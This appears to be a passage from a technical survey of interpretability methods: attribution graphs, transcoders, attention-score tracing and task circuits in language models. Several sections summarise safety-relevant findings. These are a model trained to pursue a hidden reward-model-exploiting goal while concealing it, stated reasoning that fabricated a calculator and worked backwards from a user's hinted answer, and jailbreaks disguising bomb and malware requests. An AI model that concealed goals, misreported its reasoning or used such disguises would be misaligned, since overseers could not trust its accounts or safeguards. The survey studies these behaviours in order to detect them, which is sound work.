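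Prompts in different languages share features too. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language, though the injected features had to be several times stronger than normal. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning, so pruned graphs can differ more than the underlying activity does.

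### Known and unknown names

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies with an apology and a statement that it has no record of him. It completes a sentence about him with "Pickleball" when given only the start. Training a model to continue text rewards guessing, and later training as an assistant discourages it.

The graph for the apology contains a group of features labelled "can't answer". These receive direct input from features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant, which suggests that declining is the default. Features for unfamiliar names also activate the group. The model answers the corresponding question about Michael Jordan with "Basketball". In the graph for that answer, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group.

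Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting the same features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". Contrary to prediction, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. Most of the interesting effects also required interventions that were strong compared with the features' normal activations. The researchers conclude that the circuit is only part of the explanation.

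The same features help explain one false answer. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active on this prompt, and when the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. The likely explanation is that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model could not recall a paper he had written. Other hallucinations may have different causes.

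### Stated reasoning that differs from the computation

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how it calculated the sum in that conversation, and found the same approximate and last-digit features. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic separately, so the two need not match.

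"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compares three cases in which the model wrote out its reasoning. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the attribution graph shows that it used the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. In the other two, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. In one of these, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The graph for that response shows no sign of a calculation, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because the graph is incomplete.

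The evidence in the third case is better because it does not depend on something being absent from the graph. The prompt included an answer, 4, that the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The model had to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5. According to the graph, it divided 4 by 5 and reported the result, 0.8, as the cosine. (In radians, the true value is about 0.755.) Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model consistently produced reasoning that led to them. Suggesting other answers to the square-root problem did not change the model's final answer.

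Why the model used the hint at all remains unknown. The cause probably lies in its attention patterns, which are fixed in the graph rather than explained by it. The researchers also knew roughly what mechanism to look for, so the example does not show that an auditor without such a guess would have found it.

### A refusal that came late

One prompt hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of four harmless words and asks how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word, began to comply, and refused only at the start of its next sentence. According to the graph, each of the four words contributed its own letter to the output, much like the words in the "DAG" example. No features combined the letters into the concept of a bomb before the model wrote the word.

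That doesn't explain why the model failed to refuse once it had written the word "bomb". Lindsey and colleagues suspected that it had not connected the word with the request to make something. Activating a "make a bomb" feature on that word, at ten times the strength it later reached, could make the model refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general had much less effect.

In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence also appeared to help trigger the refusal. When the researchers set these features to zero but held the attention patterns fixed, the model still refused, in different words. When they let the attention patterns respond to the change, the model continued to comply. The new-sentence features therefore mattered mainly because they changed where the model attended, which the graph could not show. Telling the model not to use punctuation made the disguised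 request somewhat more effective, which supports this reading.

### From hand labels to automatic ones

Reading such graphs is slow, even with an interactive viewer built for it. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, but validation takes longer. Anthropic estimated that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours. Part of the work is setting aside features with obvious roles, such as the many features on an addition prompt that only indicate that the text is about numbers.

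Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, replace this judgement with fixed rules. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and the program measures each feature's activation on them. On the Dallas prompt, one feature peaks on the word "is", which could suggest that it detects that word. On the other prompts it peaks on "is", "the" or "as", depending on which comes just before "capital", so the program labels it "say capital". Numerical thresholds assign each feature to one of four roles:

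- responding to one particular word
- responding to a family of related words
- responding diffusely to a relation
- promoting an upcoming word

The program then merges features that have the same role and name.

The Dallas graph for Google's Gemma-2-2B has 1,182 features, and the program grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes. A published version labelled by hand has 21 features in five supernodes. The automatic version scores higher on completeness (0.83 against 0.70) and replacement (0.53 against 0.30), but it also keeps over twenty times as many features, which would raise both scores.

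A better comparison is whether the groups work as handles on the model. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the 49 other states, suppressed the features for each state and its capital, and amplified those for Texas and Austin. The automatic groups switched the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 states and the hand-labelled ones for 38. Random features never did, and features chosen only for their influence managed 6. The hand labels covered only the Dallas graph, so both methods relied on the program's labels for the other states. The program then grouped features for other questions without further adjustment:

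| Question | Pairs tested | Automatic groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These success rates are generous because a pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of groups works, and the misses were followed by a search over intervention strengths. The random features had the same advantage, so the gap between the columns is meaningful. However, it is unclear whether the low score on paintings comes from the labels, the transcoder or the graphs, because there are no hand-labelled graphs for the other three questions.

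*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups and labels ordinary MLP neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of transcoder features. For each neuron, the program builds a profile of how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It clusters neurons with similar profiles, and a language model describes each cluster. A second model then tries to predict the profile from the description alone, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true profiles.

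The researchers compared these descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups that humans had selected for the Dallas prompt. The average scores for describing what activates a group were almost equal, at 0.774 for the program and 0.779 for the expert. The program scored higher for describing what a group does to the output, at 0.812 to the expert's 0.648. The program had an advantage, because it kept the best of 20 attempts at each description.

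*ADAG* recovered much of the expected circuit when run from start to finish on questions about state capitals. Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent on the Dallas prompt. Switching off the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Switching off the cluster for the first token of a capital city made "Texas" the top answer. Most of the 64 clusters had little effect on their own. The researchers still had to choose the number of clusters by hand.

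They also applied the program to a prompt that gets Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. Unaltered, the model gave harmful advice in 28 per cent of 50 responses, as judged by another language model. Switching off a cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88 per cent, though incoherent responses also rose, from 5 to 21 per cent. The program found its clusters using about 150 variants of the prompt, so the clusters describe a family of prompts, not just one output.

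### Use in safety assessments

Lindsey and colleagues applied tracing to a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to produce answers that the scoring system used in training would rate highly, by exploiting that system's known biases. Training had also discouraged the model from mentioning these biases. One feature representing them was active on all 100 short conversations in a test set, but on only one of the 100 when the same text appeared without the conversation format. One bias favoured adding a rhyme about the poem the model had just written. Inhibiting the bias features cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48 to about 12 per cent.

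At least one developer has since used attribution graphs in testing before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company experimented with them, among other interpretability methods, as practical tools in its alignment assessment, which looks for misaligned behaviour such as sabotage. The assessment combined them with sparse-autoencoder features and automated reviews of thousands of transcripts.

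A graph that reveals a hidden goal is useful to an auditor. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that if their method found no problem, this would be only very modest evidence that the model is not dangerous, because there is a significant chance that the graphs would miss the relevant computation.

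## Tests of whether the traced graph matches the model

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model, and the substitute can reach the same output in a different way. Training rewards a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for reproducing the outputs of the MLP blocks, regardless of how it computes them. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with no error on its training text could have learned a different function from the model's, and would then fail to match the model on unfamiliar text.

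The Copenhagen prompt may be an example. The graph from per-layer transcoders shows the chain of Copenhagen features described earlier, and Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other through later layers. The CLT's graph leaves out both, so it may be wrong about how the model arrived at "Denmark".

### Matching the output

The simplest test runs the replacement model without error terms or frozen attention and checks whether its top next-token prediction matches the original model's. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer research model, the predictions match on 50 per cent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled these prompts at random but, to exclude easy predictions, kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Agreement on unselected text might well be higher. Because the sample excludes tokens the original model got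 wrong, the test doesn't show whether the CLT reproduces the model's mistakes.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the Haiku case studies rely on the less accurate reconstruction.

The local replacement model always passes this test because of its error terms, so the important measure is how much of the graph depends on them. The replacement scores given earlier (0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders) and the completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) all come from the prompt about examiner interviews. In the CLT graph for that prompt, 39 per cent of the influence on the output started at error nodes. The general claim that CLTs do better rests on averages over 260 prompts, where switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than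 any other change. Adding features brought large but diminishing gains. CLT graphs also have shorter paths from token to output, averaging 2.3 steps against 3.7, though these figures come from a single prompt.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

If a graph correctly shows which features matter, it should predict the effect of switching one off in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence score, which counts paths of every length, predicted the size of the change better than its direct edges to the output did, and those edges predicted it better than the feature's activation alone.

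They also recorded how each ablation changed later features. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph and the measured effect had a Spearman correlation of 0.72. This statistic is 1 if both measures rank the pairs in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

The result is encouraging but has two limitations. Influence has no sign, so the comparison used only the size of each effect. A graph could therefore rank the pairs well even if it showed promotion between features as inhibition, or the reverse. Some of the agreement also comes from the intervention method, which, as in the Haiku case studies, makes direct effects appear almost automatically. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct edges are "nearly forced" to pass. If feature A excites B, and B excites C, then switching off A tests the graph only through its effect on C.

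In a stricter test, the researchers made the same change at one token position in the original model and in the local replacement model, then measured how its effects spread through later layers. They tried random changes, changes in the direction a feature reads, and changes to an earlier feature. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

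A cosine of 0.8 still leaves a sizeable gap. If both effects have length 1, they point about 37 degrees apart, and the squared length of the difference between them is

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

or 40 per cent of the squared length of the effect itself. The researchers measured an error of about this size. For the largest CLT the similarity ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.8 across different starting layers and kinds of change.

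The two models diverged over later layers. The predicted direction of the effect became gradually less accurate, while its predicted size could be far off. The researchers suspect the frozen normalisation is responsible, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the local replacement model doesn't. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test although they reproduce the model's activations more accurately, so better reconstruction does not guarantee a better match in mechanism. Per-layer transcoders scored about the same as CLTs on direction. They had a smaller error after one layer, but the errors of the largest ones grew somewhat faster after that.

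Most interventions in the case studies worked, which seems to conflict with these results, but the case studies used an easier test. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, checked only whether the effect was in the expected direction, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changed.

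In tests on the sum 36 + 59, suppressing features confirmed that separate features handle the last digit but revealed little about how they combine. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Evidence of this kind supports a claim such as "the Texas features helped to produce Austin" much better than it supports the weight on any one edge.

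### Why the heads attended where they did

The researchers kept attention patterns fixed in both models during the perturbation test, so its results do not cover how attention heads compute those patterns. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission makes the graph "essentially useless".

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the first "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model copied an earlier word, not how its attention heads picked out that word. On this prompt, the newer method explains less than the older one, which researchers had already used to explain this step in very small models. In those models, an induction head attends to a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and copies it.

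The gap is more serious on a multiple-choice question. When Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer back to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, proposed a way to fill the gap. A head decides where to attend by computing a score for each earlier position. Leaving out position encodings, the score is

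score = x(query)ᵀ · W · x(key)

Here x(query) is the residual stream at the current position, x(key) is the residual stream at the earlier position, and W combines two of the head's weight matrices. If sparse autoencoders have split both vectors into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ a_i · a_j · (v_iᵀ W v_j) + bias and error terms

The activation a_i and direction v_i belong to a feature at the current position, and a_j and v_j belong to one at the earlier position. Suppose a feature for "a name should come next" has activation 2.0, a feature for "name of an aunt" has activation 1.5, and the product in brackets is 0.6. The pair then adds 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the score. Sorting the pairs by the size of their contributions shows which ones did most to make the head attend to the earlier position. The list can be long, since 100 active features at each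 position give 10,000 pairs for a single head.

An analyst also needs to know which heads carried each edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge may pass through heads in several layers, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. With ten heads per layer, a signal crossing five layers can pass through one head or bypass them all at each layer, giving 11⁵ (about 161,000) routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each edge passes through at most one layer of attention. But effects through MLP blocks, which are linear in a transcoder graph, are then nonlinear. Kamath and colleagues warn that the resulting edges may be hard to interpret or even more specific to the one prompt.

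On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method revealed two steps. At the first "Sally", features for a first name matched features for a title on the word before it, so heads attended to "Aunt" and passed on the information that Sally is an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers altered the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the attention scores of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to alter 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest, probably because those heads otherwise compensate, much as the spare name movers did in GPT-2 small.

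On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, 1945. They attended somewhat more to correct answers in any context, and this tendency was stronger when the prompt called for a choice. Weakening these features on B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer. The researchers could not determine how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the contributions of other tokens.

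Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the one in the question, as they had assumed. Both answers traced back to similar features on the word "banana", but through different attention heads. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it clashes. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the inputs to these heads' attention scores changed "Yes" to "No". A graph with frozen attention would miss the comparison between colour and fruit, because it takes place in the attention scores.

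A head attends to a position only if that position scores higher than the others, so explaining why a head attended to "Sally" may also require explaining why it ignored everything else. The method computes the negative contributions needed for this, but the researchers still have to look for the important ones by hand. In a related approach, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space in which a head compares positions into interpretable parts, then calculates how much each part adds to a score and how much of the score remains unexplained.

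### Error nodes and circuits made of neurons

An error node has no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user disguised a request for malware, an Office macro that searches for passwords, by scrambling the spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused. In the graph, features related to refusal were active just before the response, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request. They think this is unsurprising, because a CLT is likely to do badly on text so unlike its usual input. It is still a serious weakness for safety work, because people trying to evade a model's safeguards have good reason to write unusual text.

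Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoid error nodes by tracing the model's own MLP neurons, which need no correction because they are part of the original calculation. The usual objection is that each behaviour involves too many neurons. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier researchers reached this view partly because they wrongly treated the numbers in an MLP block's output vector as its neurons, instead of the activations just before the second weight matrix. The nonlinear function acts on each of those activations separately, which encourages single neurons to take on distinct roles. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output vector.

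The main test uses subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents", and runs on the original model rather than a replacement. For each of four sentence types, the researchers ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences. They then kept the top neurons, replaced the activation of every other neuron with its average, and measured on 40 new pairs how well the model still preferred the right verb. They also ablated only the top neurons, which should remove the preference. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, similar to circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. The edges between neurons did less well, but a tenth of the candidate edges preserved more than 80 per cent of the preference.

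These are task circuits because they pool many sentences. To study a single prompt, Arora and colleagues returned to the one asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. After the researchers excluded 12 neurons by hand, the program found 257. The researchers picked out 23 with informative descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that other researchers had found in Haiku with a CLT. Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. Adjusting a single neuron, which responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of 50 such questions.

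The two teams disagree about how well neurons work as units for tracing. Ameisen and colleagues also tested neurons and found both kinds of transcoder clearly better on every measure, but they selected neurons by how strongly each was active. Arora and colleagues object that the Ameisen team never reported the more direct comparison, running the same tracing method with neurons in place of CLT features. The two studies also used different models, so neither resolves the disagreement.

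Tracing neurons also requires holding more of the model fixed. Each neuron in Llama's MLP blocks applies a function that multiplies its input by a value between 0 and 1, which itself depends on the input. Arora and colleagues fix this value at the level recorded on the prompt, along with the attention patterns and the normalisation. Their graphs are therefore just as local as those built from transcoders, and they do not solve the "Aunt Sally" problem. Li and Subramani also found that few neurons recur from prompt to prompt. Although nothing is missing from the graph, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

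### Features that were switched off

A feature can matter because something prevented it from activating. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because features for a known name suppress its "can't answer" features. Those features are inactive on the Jordan prompt, so they do not appear in its graph by default. Ameisen and colleagues found them by pairing prompts that contain a known name with prompts that contain an unknown one, such as Michael Batkin, and looking for features active on at least one prompt in each pair. They could then add the missing features to the graph by hand.

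The comparison works only if the analyst already suspects what was suppressed. Otherwise there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from. Relying on a guess also removes one of the method's main advantages, its ability to find mechanisms nobody was looking for. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that would become active if one other feature were switched off. Tracing neurons instead of features would not solve this problem in general, because keeping only the neurons that contributed most to the output can also exclude one that was held near zero.

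### Predicting wrong reasoning steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution graphs can reveal that a model has made a mistake. They replaced the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with per-layer transcoders, had the model solve problems step by step, and built a graph for each step.

The problems were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions, and school mathematics word problems from the GSM8K dataset. A program could check each step of the Boolean and arithmetic problems. For the word problems, a larger language model judged the steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial part of its judgements.

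They then reduced each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features were active, how strong and influential they were, which layers they were in and how densely they were connected. They trained a classifier to predict from this list whether the step was wrong. The baselines used no graph, only the model's internal activations or its confidence in its output. The scores below are AUROC times 100. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random wrong step as more suspect than a random correct one, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

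| Test problems | Best baseline | Graphs, same kind of problem | Graphs, one other kind | Graphs, all three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 58.81 | 75.87 | 45.77 to 61.58 | 65.18 |
| Arithmetic | 76.45 | 92.47 | 55.11 to 69.59 | 90.51 |
| GSM8K | 62.55 | 70.17 | 44.37 to 57.04 | 70.62 |

The last three columns differ in the problems used to train the classifier. When the classifier was trained on the same kind of problem, the graphs beat every baseline. Part of this advantage may come from training, because most baselines are fixed formulas. But two baselines were classifiers trained on the model's average activations, and they scored only 52 to 57, so training alone does not explain the result.

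The classifier would still raise many false alarms. To catch 95 per cent of the wrong arithmetic steps, it would have to flag 37 per cent of the correct ones, while the best baseline would flag 63 per cent. On the word problems it would flag almost 80 per cent of the correct steps. Zhao and colleagues say the method needs too much computation for routine checking and present it as a research tool.

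A classifier trained on one kind of problem transferred poorly to the others, usually scoring below the best baseline and sometimes below 50. The only exception was the classifier trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean expressions, which scored 61.58 against the baseline's 58.81. Training on all three kinds together restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several signs of error, but it needs labelled examples of each.

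The study is only indirect evidence that the graphs are faithful. A classifier can do well if wrong steps tend to produce larger or more diffuse graphs, even if many edges are wrong. On the arithmetic problems, Zhao and colleagues removed one group of measurements at a time. Removing those about connections between nodes lowered the score least, from 92.47 to 90.89, while removing those about the strength and influence of individual features lowered it to 88.31. Another group included the model's confidence in its next token, which is available without a graph, but the score was still 89.62 without that group.

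The researchers also used the graphs to correct a few errors. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 correctly but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Both corrections are selected examples. The first shows that the multiplication feature contributed to the mistake. But because a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the output, this correction does not test the longer paths in the graph, where the perturbation experiments found the largest disagreements.

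## Circuits compared across many prompts of one task

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but most earlier circuit research on language models covered a whole task. Researchers wrote many prompts that called for the same skill, looked for the parts of the model that mattered on average, and reported one circuit as the mechanism behind the skill. More recently, researchers have extracted a circuit for each prompt or each kind of prompt in these tasks and compared them. Their results differ on how much the circuits have in common, largely because they compared different things.

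### One circuit per task

The best-known task circuit is the one Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. They sorted the circuit's 26 attention heads into seven types. In the sentence about Mary and John, duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the same repetition in two steps. The previous-token heads mark each word with the identity of the word before it, and the induction heads use those marks to find where "John" appeared earlier. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass the result to the end of the sentence, where it shifts the name movers' attention from "John" to "Mary". The other two types are backup name movers, which are normally idle, and negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

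Wang and colleagues needed many rounds of patching to find these heads. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It treats every route from one part's output to a later part's input as an edge. Working backwards from the model's output, it replaces each edge's value with the one from a corrupted prompt, and drops the edge if the output hardly changes. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Methods of this kind run the model twice to score each edge, or about 65,000 times for a single prompt.

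Edge attribution patching, a later method by Syed and colleagues, avoids this cost by estimating all the scores at once from gradients:

edge score ≈ (clean value − corrupted value) × slope of the output score

The estimate goes wrong when the output score doesn't change at a constant rate with an edge's value. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with the value up to 1 and then stays flat, and the edge carries 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing the clean value with the corrupted one would lower the score by 1, but the slope at the clean value is 0, so the estimate is 0. A variant called EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the slope over several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. In this example the average slope is 0.5, so the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct.

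With any of these methods, researchers usually average each edge's score over all the prompts and keep just enough of the highest-scoring edges for the circuit to reproduce a chosen share of the model's behaviour, commonly 80 per cent. Researchers therefore had several years of circuit results about whole tasks in language models before they shifted their focus to single prompts with attribution graphs.

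### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Averaging assumes that the model handles every prompt of the task in the same way. Suppose it instead uses one method on half of the prompts and another on the rest. One edge scores 0.8 on the first half and 0 on the second, and another edge does the reverse. Both average 0.4, which is above the cutoff, so the circuit contains two edges that never matter on the same prompt.

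Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks in one dataset. Half of it was addition ("10 + 50 =") and half was entity binding, in which the model has to recall which object is in which box. They extracted circuits from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, keeping the top 5 per cent of edges. Their faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit alone does as well as the full model and 0 if it does only as well as a model with every edge corrupted. The score can fall below 0.

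| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for addition is useless for entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding is nearly useless for addition, yet the circuit for a mixture of the two tasks does well on both. Of the mixture circuit's edges, 28 per cent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. A high score across a set of prompts is therefore no evidence that the prompts share a mechanism.

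Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (three people in the sentence instead of two), the syntax (passive instead of active) or the subject matter. They extracted a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on other variants of the same task. The table shows whether the circuits for each pair of variants worked on each other's prompts, allowing for sampling noise.

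| Task | Pairs | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies about three quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. The one-way transfers are also ambiguous, because a circuit for sentences with three people may contain everything needed for sentences with two. The best evidence for separate mechanisms is the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. Four of them come from IOI, the standard example of a task with a single circuit. The circuits for sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated pattern, transferred every time, so a change of wording does not always change the mechanism.

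Some of the differences are gradual. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on questions of that kind and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer and the overlap between circuits both fell steadily as the positions moved apart. Overlap, measured as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, was between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their edge scores before averaging, so that each group gets its own circuit. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

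When circuits differ gradually across prompts, the number of distinct circuits depends on the similarity threshold the analyst chooses. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and scored every edge of Gemma-2-2B on each group. Sun counted two groups as equivalent if the rank correlation between their edge scores was above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.6 gave about five families of groups, such as problems with equally long numbers and problems where the first number is longer. A threshold of 0.4 gave one family, and as the threshold approached 1, each of the 64 groups became its own family.

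The families are not arbitrary, though. The model did better when the longer number came first, and swapping the two numbers sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 per cent. Since order doesn't affect the sum, the model does not seem to apply one general procedure for addition.

### Families of IOI circuits

Both of these studies grouped their prompts in advance. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt and looked for groups afterwards. They used 3,000 IOI prompts, made from 15 wordings in two name orders, with GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. For each model, they traced every prompt it answered correctly.

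The ACC++ method traces why each head attends where it does, which attribution graphs leave out. It splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of directions, much as Kamath and colleagues do with pairs of learned features, but it takes the directions from the head's own weights. Whatever one earlier part of the model writes along one of these directions is a candidate signal. ACC++ removes these signals in order of their effect on the attention weight, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. It records the removed signals as the cause of the head's attention, then repeats the process on the parts that sent them until it reaches the input.

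The threshold is 2.5 times the weight each position would get if the head spread its attention evenly over the positions it can attend to. At the end of a 20-token prompt, this is 0.125. The trace needs only one run of the model, with no transcoder or corrupted prompt. IOI traces in GPT-2 small average 85 nodes and 154 edges.

The circuits for different IOI prompts fell into clusters, with no single circuit for the whole task. What separated the clusters depended on the model. In GPT-2 small, the circuits clustered mainly by the order of the names. In Pythia, they clustered by wording, so sentences about "working at" a place had different circuits from sentences about "commuting to" it. In Gemma, the prompt's form had a weaker influence, and the clusters for some wordings overlapped.

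Franco and colleagues compared a typical prompt from each of the two GPT-2 clusters:

- "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" (answer: Justin, named first)
- "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" (answer: Kelly, named second)

Both circuits use the same name mover, head 9 in layer 9, for the same job, but the signals that direct its attention differ so much that their cosine similarity is negative. In the sentence about Kelly, four heads mark her name as the second item of a pair, and an S-inhibition head writes a matching mark at the end of the sentence, which directs the name mover to "Kelly". This mechanism cannot pick out Justin, who is the first item of his pair, so the model relies on more general marks for words in parallel positions.

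A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals after looking at texts where each signal was strong. By Franco and colleagues' test, 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small are interpretable, 50 per cent in Pythia and 31 per cent in Gemma. The test is lenient, since a description only has to fit the signal's strongest examples reliably better than random ones. The exact explanation about pairs could therefore be wrong, but the negative similarity doesn't depend on it.

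Other parts of the circuit varied less; for example, head 9 in layer 5 received almost the same signals in both sentences. In Pythia, the circuits for the two wordings used many of the same heads in the same roles, attached to different words, so two families do not always differ much in mechanism. When the researchers ran IOI in four languages, the models reused the same components but often with signals specific to one language. Circuits for related languages were more alike.

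ACC++ finds the signals that keep a head's attention in place, which may not be the signals the model needs to produce the answer. Franco and colleagues checked this by removing selected signals, which often measurably changed the model's IOI performance.

### Consistency and specificity

IOI is an artificial task, and the disagreement about its circuit might not extend to other tasks. Li and Subramani compared circuits across six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They extracted circuits from each of five models using EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps the total attribution constant from layer to layer.

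They measure consistency by reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. They define the task circuit as the units found in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

The specificity gap measures whether a circuit matters more to its own task than to the others:

gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

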